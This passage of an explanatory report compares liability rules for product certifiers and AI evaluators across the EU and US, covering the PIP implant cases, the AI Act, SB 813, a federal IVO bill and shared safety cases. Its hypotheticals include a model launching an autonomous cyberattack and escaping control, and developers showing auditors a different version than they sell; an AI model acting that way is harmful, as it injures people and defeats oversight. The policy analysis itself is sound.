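The French and German courts judged the same certificates under different liability rules. In France, anyone whose fault causes harm must generally compensate the victim. Someone outside a contract can also rely on a breach of it if the breach injured them. German law is more selective, and a claimant must usually show an unlawful injury to a protected interest such as health, or the breach of a statute meant to protect people in their position.

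In 2020 the Bundesgerichtshof considered whether PIP's victims could meet these conditions. A health insurer was claiming €50,287 from TÜV for operations on 26 women, or about €1,900 each. The insurer first argued that TÜV's contract with PIP also protected the patients. The judges rejected this because PIP had signed the contract to get its implants onto the market. TÜV's work, which the patients could not see, had not led them to choose the implants, and the CE mark was a legal requirement rather than a special sign of quality.

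The insurer succeeded with a second argument. The judges held that the rules on notified bodies do exist to protect patients, so a patient can sue for a breach of them. Otherwise, a notified body would have a reason to be lenient, because the manufacturer could sue it for breach of contract if it was too strict, but nobody could sue it if it was too lax. The judges added that a manufacturer's insolvency does not by itself justify making somebody else pay. They sent the case back to the appeal court in Nuremberg, which still had to establish whether TÜV had done anything wrong.

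After 2020 the two countries' rules were therefore closer than the results suggest. The facts before the judges mattered at least as much as the rules. In Ms Schmitt's case, the appeal court had ruled out a breach of duty in January 2014. The French judges who held TÜV liable in 2021 had the findings of a criminal investigation, including PIP's purchase records and the auditors' statements. Even so, the Versailles court had cleared TÜV only a month before the Aix court held it liable, so nobody could have been sure how a French case would end.

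The French reasoning could tempt certifiers to check less. TÜV was in trouble partly because its auditors had looked at the purchasing department, and a certifier that had never looked there might have had a better defence. Regulators can remove this temptation by making the important checks compulsory. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation does this by requiring notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. A contract listing the records that AI evaluators must read would serve the same purpose.

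### Which AI systems need a notified body

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, also uses notified bodies, but only for some of the systems it calls high-risk. One group is AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices and lifts. The notified body that checks the product must also check the AI. The EU postponed these rules in 2026, and they will now apply from August 2, 2028.

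The other group covers sensitive uses of AI, for which the rules will apply from December 2, 2027. Most developers in this group, such as companies that sell software for ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers, may assess their own systems without a notified body. The exception is biometrics, which includes systems that identify people by their faces or try to detect their emotions. A developer of such a system may assess it alone only if it has fully applied official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise, including when none exist, it needs a notified body. When police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public regulator acts as the notified body.

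A notified body under the AI Act can examine the developer's documents and test data, and ask for more tests. If it has exhausted every other reasonable way of checking the system, it can ask for access to the trained model. Its certificates last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. It must carry liability insurance unless the state takes on that liability, and it is fully responsible for its subcontractors' work. Authorities can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if it breaks the main rules on its competence and independence.

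These rules deal with some of what went wrong at PIP. The insurance should help victims, although the Act sets no minimum amount. But the Act requires only periodic audits of a developer's quality system and doesn't expressly require any to be unannounced. A developer could cheat as PIP did, by showing the auditors a different version of its product from the one it sells. A notified body could guard against this by buying access to the product anonymously and comparing its answers with those of the certified version.

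### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, do not need assessment by a notified body. The AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful ones to evaluate their models and reduce serious risks. Developers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

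Code participants promise to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models for serious risks, in addition to their own tests. A developer does not need an outside evaluator if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. It also does not need one if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found no one suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

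The evaluators must have enough access, information and time, and the developer may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission. Code participants also promise to give some independent researchers free access after release. The participants must not take legal action against these researchers for their tests or findings if the researchers follow rules on matters such as users' privacy and public safety. This protects evaluators from legal action by the developers they criticise, but not by a victim who says they missed something.

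The developer remains responsible for the result. It decides whether the risk is acceptable and sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model, including any available reports from outside evaluators. It can pass on an evaluator's report without endorsing it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has no similar power over evaluators, and the Code does not require them to carry insurance.

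An outside evaluator is therefore in a different legal position from TÜV. The German judges relied on a statute that gave notified bodies continuing duties to protect patients. The Code is voluntary, and an evaluator who tests a model has no legal duty to monitor it afterwards. A victim would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

### The new rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation for defective software. It covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and replaces a 1985 directive, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software that isn't supplied as part of a business.

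The victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim, so in the earlier hospital example the injured patients could use the directive, but the hospitals could not use it to recover lost income.

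The directive calls the businesses that can be liable "economic operators", and the first is the manufacturer. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration. A component can be software, so the developer of an AI model inside somebody else's product could be liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in Europe, or, if neither exists, the company that stores and ships the product. Anyone who substantially changes a product outside the manufacturer's control counts as a manufacturer too. A shop or other distributor is liable if it doesn't name a responsible business in the EU or its own supplier within a month of being asked.

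Businesses that are liable for the same harm are jointly and severally liable, and they cannot exclude this liability in their contracts with customers.

Neither notified bodies nor evaluators are on the list. Testing or certifying a product does not make somebody its manufacturer. An evaluator could still become liable if it supplied part of the product. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives dangerous medical advice and sells the developer a filter to block such answers. If a defect in the filter leads to an injury, the evaluator could be liable as the maker of a component, however careful it was. Evaluators that also sell safety tools should consider this risk when they buy insurance.

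The directive also helps victims get evidence. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose the evidence it has, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. A court can also presume a defect or its causal link to the harm when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. An AI developer might have to hand over an evaluator's report that it had hoped to keep private. The directive does not require an evaluator to disclose evidence if the evaluator is not a defendant under it, so a victim who wants the evaluator's own notes must rely on national procedure.

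Each EU country has to write these rules into its own law by December 9, 2026. Germany's government approved a bill to do so in December 2025. The deadline alone does not give victims a claim against a private company. If their country misses it, judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and victims may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

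The Commission's abandoned 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have helped with claims based on fault by having judges presume, in some cases, that a defendant's breach of duty had caused an AI system's harmful output. The proposal was not limited to manufacturers, so it might have helped people suing a certifier. Without it, they must prove under national law that the breach caused the harm, as PIP's victims did.

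### When the maker of a certified AI product is insolvent

Suppose that in 2029 a woman in Lyon uses an app that calculates her insulin doses. A notified body has certified the app, which runs on a general-purpose model that an outside evaluator tested under the Code of Practice. The app recommends a dangerous dose, and she suffers permanent injuries that a court values at €2 million. The app's maker is insolvent, and its insurance pays only €500,000.

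She should first look for another economic operator. If the model itself was defective, its developer is liable as the maker of a component and must pay the remaining €1.5 million, and has little hope of getting a contribution from the app's maker. If the model worked properly and the app's maker had given it the wrong units for blood sugar, the model's developer owes her nothing. An importer might still have to pay if the app's maker was outside the EU.

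If no economic operator can pay, she can seek compensation from the notified body, but she has to prove that it was at fault, and the certificate alone does not prove this. She would have a good case if the notified body had seen reports of several earlier overdoses and renewed the certificate without asking about them. Her case would be much weaker if the maker had hidden those reports and nothing else looked wrong. She would also have to show that a proper investigation would have led to the app being withdrawn or corrected before she was injured. If she succeeded, a French court could order the notified body to pay the whole €1.5 million, even if the app's maker was mostly to blame. A German court could do the same if German courts treated the current rules on notified bodies as they treated the old ones in 2020.

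Her claim against the outside evaluator would be the weakest, because it had probably tested the model only for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. She would have a better argument if the evaluator had called the model safe for medical use in its report, or had noticed dosing errors and left them out.

If all these claims fail, she may receive no more than the insurance money. The Product Liability Directive allows but does not require countries to set up compensation schemes, preferably without taxpayers' money, for victims whose defendants are insolvent.

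## United States laws and bills on AI auditors

The EU's AI Act gives notified bodies a legal role and requires them to carry insurance. AI assessors in the United States had no comparable status until 2026, when legislators began to create one. In July, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require the largest developers to hire a licensed assessor. In September, California enacted a law that will let assessors apply for official recognition. Both texts call the approved assessor an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that government has designated or licensed to assess AI developers, but they give IVOs different roles and liability. California's IVOs will sell a voluntary service and remain open to ordinary negligence claims. Federal IVOs would carry out compulsory assessments, and victims of a catastrophe could almost never sue them.

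### California's voluntary scheme

California's governor signed SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. The law sets no date for the first designation. Summaries that mention a new state safety commission or a July 2027 deadline describe earlier drafts.

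Developers do not have to hire an IVO. To become one, an auditor must show its qualifications and list the tests and methods it proposes to use. The agency will therefore approve the auditor's competence rather than each audit, and it must state on its website that publishing criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system. Customers may still miss the distinction when a developer advertises that a "state-designated" organisation has examined its model.

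The law allows an IVO to accept payment at market rates from the developer it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. When it designates IVOs, the agency must consider whether they are free of the developer's control and whether their financial relationships affect their judgement. The second test is broad enough to cover more than the fee. For example, if Accenture's Faculty business applied, the agency would have to look at Accenture's arrangement to promote Anthropic's products.

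If an IVO's report proves false, the agency can suspend or end the IVO's designation. The agency's procedures must take account of misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence or integrity. SB 813 does not provide for fines or stop an auditor that has lost its designation from auditing, so the sanction will matter only if customers care about the designation.

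### From a presumption of care to a piece of evidence

Early drafts of SB 813 offered developers much more legal protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the official summaries of successive versions, shows that California's attorney general would have designated private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for three-year terms to certify AI models and applications. If someone sued a developer over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, provided that the product was certified when the harm occurred.

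The presumption was rebuttable, so a victim could have defeated it by, for example, proving that the developer had hidden a dangerous test result. Its legal effect would have been limited, because a victim who sues for negligence must already prove carelessness. Its main effect would probably have been on juries, which would have started from the certificate and looked for a reason to depart from it. It would also have made certificates more valuable to developers, giving them more reason to look for a lenient certifier.

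Legislators removed the presumption when they replaced the certifying bodies with IVOs. For a time, the bill would have taken effect only if the legislature also enacted AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors. The final text omits that condition and includes its own definition of an AI auditor.

In place of the presumption, SB 813 makes an audit under a standard identified by the agency "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A jury can hear about the audit and weigh it with the other evidence. The clause applies whatever the audit's result, so victims can use it too. If an audit warned of a weakness and the developer ignored it, the audit could be the victim's best evidence.

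The clause applies to lawsuits over developing, modifying or using an AI system. It does not cover claims against the auditor, who remains subject to the ordinary American rules on careless statements and inspections. SB 813 adds only that failing to meet one of the agency's standards does not by itself create liability. A victim would still have to show that the auditor owed them a duty and did not take reasonable care, though a judge might well treat the missed standard as evidence of carelessness.

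### Two kinds of audit in the federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require two audits with different purposes for models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations.

Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had substantially followed their own published safety frameworks. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period would also need an IVO, licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and its implementation were good enough.

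If a framework promises one test of hacking skill a year and the developer runs it, the compliance auditor would have nothing to criticise. But the IVO ought to object if the developer has released three much stronger models since the test.

The lead auditor would sign the yearly compliance report to certify its results. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The bill sets no penalty for a compliance auditor whose report is false, creates no licence that could be revoked, and does not protect auditors from lawsuits. Someone harmed by a careless compliance audit would rely on the same rules as the hospital group and patients in the earlier example.

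An IVO would have much more power. It could demand unredacted records and speak to the developer's staff, and its report would have to describe any serious limit on its access. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Commerce Department official and the developer at the same time. By contrast, OpenAI was able to comment on the tone of the METR and Redwood report before anyone outside had read it. The bill does not prohibit an IVO from showing a developer a draft, but the official could ask for the unredacted report and supporting materials, which might reveal what had changed.

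The developer could remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from the public version of the report, but that version would have to explain what kind of material was missing and why. If the attorney general or a participating state thought a developer had removed too much, the Commerce Department official would have to review the removals.

### What the IVO's lead partner would certify

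The IVO's lead partner, or an official with similar responsibility, would sign each assessment and certify four things: the report is accurate and leaves out nothing material, the IVO was qualified to do the work, it had no conflicts of interest, and it followed the regulations. The bill does not let the partner qualify the first statement with "as far as I know", so a partner who had read only a summary of the work could not honestly sign it.

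The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with large medical benefits could therefore pass with a level of risk that would cause a less useful model to fail, so an IVO's approval would not show that the risk was tiny. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, by contrast, set a fixed limit on risk whatever the benefits.

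The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the response was adequate. This second signed opinion would be more a prediction than a statement of fact, because the partner would be vouching for repairs that the developer might not yet have made.

If the IVO decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, for example because the model had gained new abilities, it would also have to tell both the developer and the official within seven days. The seven days would run from the decision, not from the new evidence, so a careless IVO could delay the notice by deciding slowly. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then restrict or suspend the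 model, a power that backed none of the evaluators in the 2026 exercises.

### Subcontractors and the whole assessment

An IVO could give parts of an assessment to specialists, such as a laboratory that tests knowledge of dangerous biology. The IVO would remain "fully responsible" for the assessment and the report, including the lead partner's certificate. A subcontractor would have the same duties as the IVO for its part of the work, including those on conflicts of interest and staff qualifications.

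The arrangement resembles the role of a group auditor under ISA 600, except that the subcontractor would also answer directly for breaking the rules. The subcontractor could not tell the regulator that only the lead body could be at fault, which is what TÜV Rheinland's French company told the courts in the PIP case.

Full responsibility should give an IVO a reason to check its subcontractors, but the bill sets no minimum for those checks. The Commerce Department would have to issue regulations on minimum requirements for assessments, and it could include a rule like the French one on cross-review. Without such a rule, an IVO might not discover until after an accident that it knew too little about a laboratory's work.

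### How an IVO would lose its licence

The bill requires the Commerce Department to write rules for when it must revoke an IVO's licence. The grounds include misconduct, such as abandoning the assessment plan that the IVO submitted with its application or losing independence from the AI industry. The department must also revoke the licence if technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete.

Under the most demanding rule, an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to have acceptable mitigation. It could keep the licence only by proving that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure came from the developer's inaction and not from any deficiency in its own work.

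An IVO could not defend itself by proving that it had taken reasonable care, as an auditor sued over a prospectus can. If it used the best methods available and missed a danger nobody yet knew how to detect, it would still lose its licence, because it had not reported the weakness. The rule resembles the strict liability of a company that issues a false prospectus, except that the IVO would lose its business instead of paying damages.

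A disaster would not automatically trigger the rule. An IVO could argue that the model's benefits had outweighed its risk when measured in advance, and that the disaster was an unlikely event. An IVO could also lose its licence even if nobody was hurt, if a later assessment showed that the safeguards had been inadequate all along.

Such a strict rule would appeal to regulators because they would not need to prove carelessness in a field with few agreed standards. But it would also encourage defensive reporting. An IVO could protect itself by listing every weakness it can imagine and recommending an expensive remedy for each. The developer would then have to guess which warnings the IVO meant seriously.

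Revocation could also be too severe to use. If only three IVOs had the staff to assess the largest developers, closing one would increase the other two's workload by half. The official must revoke the licence after making the required finding, but might be reluctant to make it. Britain's competition authority had a similar fear about losing one of the four largest audit firms. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on how many IVOs there are and whether they can meet demand.

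### Immunity in exchange for a licence

The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its fines apply only to developers. A developer that refused an IVO access, or misled the Commerce Department in its report on how it responded to an assessment, could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. An IVO that lied in its report could lose its licence, and its staff might also face prosecution under the general federal law against knowingly lying to a government agency.

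Victims would have almost no claim against the IVO, because an IVO that was licensed when it did the assessment would be immune under federal and state law from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk. The immunity would remain even if the official later revoked the licence because of that same faulty assessment. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, which accompanied the July text, covers subcontracting and the ban on misrepresentation but omits the immunity.

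The only exception is for people killed or seriously injured by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other products in health emergencies. Under that definition, the wrongdoer must have acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious danger that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, which is more than a civil claim usually requires. An IVO that had followed its duties and the official's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

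A procedural rule could matter even more, because the victim could not demand the IVO's internal documents until the IVO had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case and the court had ruled. Victims would therefore need to describe misconduct convincingly before they could obtain internal messages like those in the Brumadinho case, unless a prosecutor or whistleblower had already made them public.

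The immunity has odd limits because it depends on the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. There must be a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out an autonomous cyberattack or similar crime, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The corrupted drug orders in the hospital example would probably not qualify, because the agents made errors and did not attack anyone. An IVO that had carelessly approved that model could therefore face the whole $100 million claim, even though it could be immune if the model carried out a cyberattack that caused $2 billion of damage.

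The word "foreseeable" creates another problem. The immunity might not cover a danger that nobody could have foreseen, but a negligence claim would probably fail in that case anyway. If an expert IVO should have foreseen the danger, that strengthens both the victim's negligence case and the IVO's claim to immunity.

The bill's definition of property excludes falls in share value, so investors' losses would not count towards the $1 billion. But the immunity covers all claims for loss resulting from the catastrophe. If the developer had named an IVO as an expert in a prospectus, the IVO could therefore argue that the immunity also protected it from investors suing under section 11 of the Securities Act.

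A reasonable argument for shielding IVOs is that the bill would require them only for developers with billions of dollars in revenue, which are far better able to pay for a disaster than a small assessor. But the shield removes a source of money when the developer cannot pay, and the bill does not make up for this by requiring IVOs to carry insurance.

The federal bill and the Californian law therefore give very different answers to the same questions.

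| Question | California, SB 813 | Federal bill, yearly compliance audit | Federal bill, IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers buy it? | No | Yes, large developers | Yes, the largest developers |
| Who signs? | No rule | The lead auditor | The IVO's lead partner |
| What does the signature certify? | No rule | The results of the audit | The report is accurate and complete, and the IVO was qualified, independent and followed the rules |
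| Who answers for subcontracted work? | No rule | No rule | The IVO for everything, and the subcontractor for its part |
| What can the regulator do about a false report? | Suspend or end the designation | Nothing to the auditor under the bill | Revoke the licence |
| What can victims do? | Use the audit as evidence against the developer, or sue the auditor for negligence | Sue the auditor for negligence | Sue the IVO over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct causing death or serious injury |

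### A subcontractor's faulty test

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue hires an IVO under the federal bill. The IVO asks a specialist laboratory to test the developer's model for hacking skill. The laboratory accidentally gives the model broken tools, so the model fails tasks it could have completed. Nobody at the IVO looks at the raw results. The lead partner certifies a report that the safeguards are adequate. Four months later the model attacks a hospital network and a power company without human direction. Eighty people suffer serious injuries, and the total loss is $2 billion, including $1.6 billion in property damage.

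The IVO would very probably lose its licence. It did not report the weakness, and it could not blame the laboratory, because it was fully responsible for the assessment. Its best argument would be that the model's benefits justified the risk, but the official would ask how it could know that without a working test. The laboratory would have broken its duties under the bill if its testing fell short of the regulations. It holds no licence, but the official could refuse to approve an IVO's plan that named it as a subcontractor.

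The lead partner believed the false certificate was true when signing it, so this isn't a knowing misrepresentation, and the bill contains no penalty for signing carelessly. The developer would also face no fine under these provisions if it had given the IVO proper access and carried out its other duties.

The victims would turn first to the developer, which they could sue for negligence because the bill leaves general state injury laws in place. If a California court heard the case, and the assessment had also followed a standard identified under SB 813, the jury could consider the assessment but would not have to treat it as proof that the developer had taken care. The IVO would be immune because the laboratory's mistake and the partner's failure to check were careless rather than wilful.

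If a court put 60% of the fault on the developer, 25% on the laboratory and 15% on the IVO, the developer would have to pay the whole $2 billion under joint and several liability. The immunity appears to bar a claim for contribution against the IVO, so the developer would bear the IVO's $300 million share itself. Under proportionate liability, the victims might lose that $300 million instead. American states differ on whether a court may assign fault to somebody the victim cannot sue.

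The laboratory's position is much less certain. The bill makes a subcontractor "stand in the place of" the IVO, and the laboratory would argue that it therefore shares the IVO's immunity. The victims would reply that the phrase introduces a list of duties, and that the immunity protects only an organisation that held a licence. The victims' reading fits the words better, but it has the strange result that the small laboratory could be liable for the full $2 billion while the IVO that chose it, supervised it and signed the report would pay nothing. Specialists might refuse to work for IVOs without a promise of reimbursement.

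If the lead partner had instead learned about the broken tools and signed anyway to keep the client, the injured people could try to prove wilful misconduct. The partner would say that the aim was to keep a contract, not to achieve anything wrongful. The hospital and the power company still could not sue the IVO for their property damage, because the exception covers only death and serious injury. It is also unclear whether the partner could be personally liable, because the immunity in this bill mentions only the IVO, while the vaccine law that supplied the definition of wilful misconduct expressly protects employees as well as companies.

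In a third version, the laboratory's tests work, and the IVO reports the model's hacking skill. It recommends keeping the model off the open internet, but the developer connects it anyway. The IVO should keep its licence if following its recommendation would have prevented the harm. Its written warning would also be strong evidence for the victims in their lawsuits against the developer. This reason to put warnings in writing is the most sensible incentive in the bill.

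### The bill in December 2026

The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House. At the start of December, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI.

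The main dispute has been over state laws, not IVOs' liability. The July text would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits, or report incidents. Trahan's office listed Illinois's SB 315 and statutes in California and New York among the laws this clause was aimed at. California's SB 813 would probably survive, because it requires nothing of developers.

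The bill grew out of a June draft that would have overridden state rules for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, was still attacking the three-year ban in December. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The July text was worse in this respect from his point of view, since its ban has no end date.

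On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would set a national minimum and let states keep stricter laws. She had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July version was therefore the only complete text, and its rules on immunity and subcontracting could still change.

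Trahan's revised bill also had little time to pass, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, and this one ends in early January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House. Trahan will be in the majority and could reintroduce the bill. But Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing, so whatever the new Congress considers first may not include IVOs.

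### Two verifiers of equal rank

Neither SB 813 nor the federal bill covers reports that two assessors sign as equals. The federal rule on subcontractors applies when one organisation has hired the other. If a developer retained two licensed IVOs directly, neither would be the other's subcontractor, and nobody would clearly be responsible for the whole report.

Suppose IVO A tests a model for hacking and IVO B tests it for biological weapons. Both lead partners sign a joint report and certify that the report is accurate and complete. A's hacking test is faulty, and the model carries out a cyberattack. On a literal reading, both IVOs have verified the model and neither reported the weakness, so both lose their licences. The exception would not help B, even though B did its work perfectly, because it applies only if an IVO had identified the failure.

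That result would be defensible if B had agreed to review A's work, as French auditors must, but harsh if the two had openly divided the assessment, as Indian auditors may. The certificate in the bill points towards the French approach, since B's partner vouches for the whole report, including A's pages. Yet the bill would give B a right to see only the developer's records, not A's raw data, and A might have promised the developer to keep its own files confidential.

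Disagreement between the two IVOs would be just as awkward. If A recommended disconnecting the model from the internet and B thought better monitoring was enough, the developer would choose B's cheaper remedy. If that remedy failed, A could point to its recommendation, but B could do so only if it persuaded the official that better monitoring would have been adequate if the developer had done it properly. The bill has no equivalent of the French rule that a joint report must give each firm's conclusion when they differ, so the report might not record the IVOs' disagreement unless they insisted on it.

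The question matters less for victims of a catastrophe, because the immunity would prevent them from suing either IVO for carelessness. It would matter a great deal in smaller accidents that the immunity doesn't cover. A court would then have to apply the general rules on shared fault, with no statute to help it decide whether B had taken responsibility for A's test by signing a joint report. The same is true of any two assessors who sign a report together in California.

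California's agency could fill the gap without new legislation. It must align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, so it could require joint signatories either to review each other's work or to state who examined what. AS 1206 already requires such a statement from American auditors who divide responsibility. If Congress passed the bill, the Commerce Department could include similar requirements in its assessment regulations.

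Under the bill, the official could also get a second opinion without a joint signature by ordering another assessment to reproduce or validate the first one's findings. Each IVO would then sign its own report and risk its own licence. In the example, a second IVO that repeated the hacking test with working tools would probably have discovered A's mistake, which B's signature on the joint report did not reveal.

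## Who answers for each claim in a shared AI safety case

When two assessors sign one report as equals, readers have to guess who checked what. A safety case makes this easier because it breaks its conclusion into smaller claims, and assessors can sign each one separately. Someone must also answer for the reasoning that joins the claims, and it is much less obvious who that should be.

### What developers and researchers have proposed

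Buhl and colleagues treat a system as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise, and expect the developer to explain how confident it is in each claim and in the conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the conclusion to deployment "in a given context", so whoever signs it vouches for the model and also makes a judgement about who will use it and which systems it will connect to.

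OpenAI took up the idea after the Hugging Face attack. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on September 28, 2026, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to assess rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants.

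Under the post's sign-off rules, as the blogger thezvi summarised them in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve the run. Staff record their dissents in "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. thezvi wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes too, so that one level of management would not hold all the power to approve. All three approvers work for OpenAI. As is common with joint signatures, their approvals leave open whether the head of safety is vouching for the whole case or only for the safeguards.

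According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, these guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use or release of the finished model. OpenAI described its decisions about use and release in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient. It said an internal advisory group "may" review these judgements, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. OpenAI's own people therefore decide whether the argument as a whole holds.

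Outside reviewers could take on some of that work. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers pairing one of the four largest accounting firms with an evaluation firm. The accountants would presumably be better at checking records, and the evaluators at judging technical evidence. But a compliance review, like the yearly audit in the federal bill, would not determine whether the developer's framework was good enough.

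### Finding the person who should explain a mistake

None of these proposals traces every task to a named person or organisation. Ryan, Porter and colleagues at the University of York in England have designed a way to do so for AI in cars, medical devices and other safety-critical systems. Their paper, *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, adds a map of responsibilities to the safety case. Each entry links a person, organisation or AI system to a decision, action or omission, and records the kind of responsibility involved.

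The York team distinguishes four kinds of responsibility. People have role responsibility for the tasks of their jobs, and causal responsibility for what their conduct helps bring about. An AI system can also cause harm, but it cannot answer for it. Legal responsibility can mean paying compensation or facing punishment. People are morally responsible, in the team's sense, if others can fairly ask them to justify what they did. Whether they deserve blame depends on their justification.

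The team first maps the planned tasks, then asks how each could go wrong and who would be affected. It tested the method on a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and lost the predicted path each time, so its warning came late. The safety driver was distracted and intervened too late. She faced criminal liability for endangerment, but prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable.

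The map also includes Uber's inadequate risk assessment and its failure to monitor the driver's attention, both of which had left her with more of the risk. Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for an operator who takes the blame for other people's decisions. A small evaluator could be in the same position if a developer gave it four days to test a model and then pointed to its signature after an accident.

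Uber appears on the map as a single company because the accident report named no individuals there, so the map cannot show which manager should explain the risk assessment. The team also drew the map from a finished investigation, which is much easier than predicting an accident. It designed the method for AI with a specific task and left out general models such as ChatGPT, though it thought they might also raise the problem of many hands. A general model has far more possible uses, so a map of who should prevent each harm would be much harder to complete.

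### A hypothetical case with four claims

Suppose a developer wants to release a model with strong hacking skills. It hires evaluator A to measure the skills and evaluator B to attack the safeguards meant to stop criminals from using those skills. The safety case has four claims.

| Claim | Content | Natural signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The model that A and B tested is the one the developer is releasing | Developer |
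| Capability | The model's skill is below a set threshold: it cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help | Evaluator A |
| Safeguards | The safeguards resist people who try to use the model for attacks | Evaluator B |
| Release | Given the other three claims, release is safe enough | None |

For each of the first three claims in the table, one organisation controls the main evidence. Only the developer knows for certain which version it is putting on its servers. A ran the hacking tests, and B attacked the safeguards.

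None of the three parties has all the knowledge the release claim requires. A does not know how often a criminal could get past the safeguards, and B does not know how much damage the model could do if one succeeded. The developer has both reports, but it may not have seen the raw results, and it profits from the release. Perhaps none of the three knows how well hospitals and power companies defend their networks. Someone also has to justify the threshold, because A can truthfully report that the model is below the threshold without agreeing that it is set at the right level.

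The developer can hardly avoid making the release claim, since it decides whether to release the model. But readers wanted outside evaluators because they did not trust the developer's word, and its signature would leave them relying on that word for the most important claim. An evaluator's signature would be more reassuring, but the evaluator would know less than the developer. The signatories also cannot rely on one another for this claim in the way that directors rely on certified accounts in a prospectus, because no expert has certified how the parts of the safety case fit together.

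### How likely all four claims are to be true

Suppose a safety case rests on four claims, each 95% likely to be true, and that errors in them are independent. The chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, a developer would need each claim to be about 98.7% likely. Real safety cases have many more claims, and with twenty claims at 95% each, the chance that all are true falls to about 36%.

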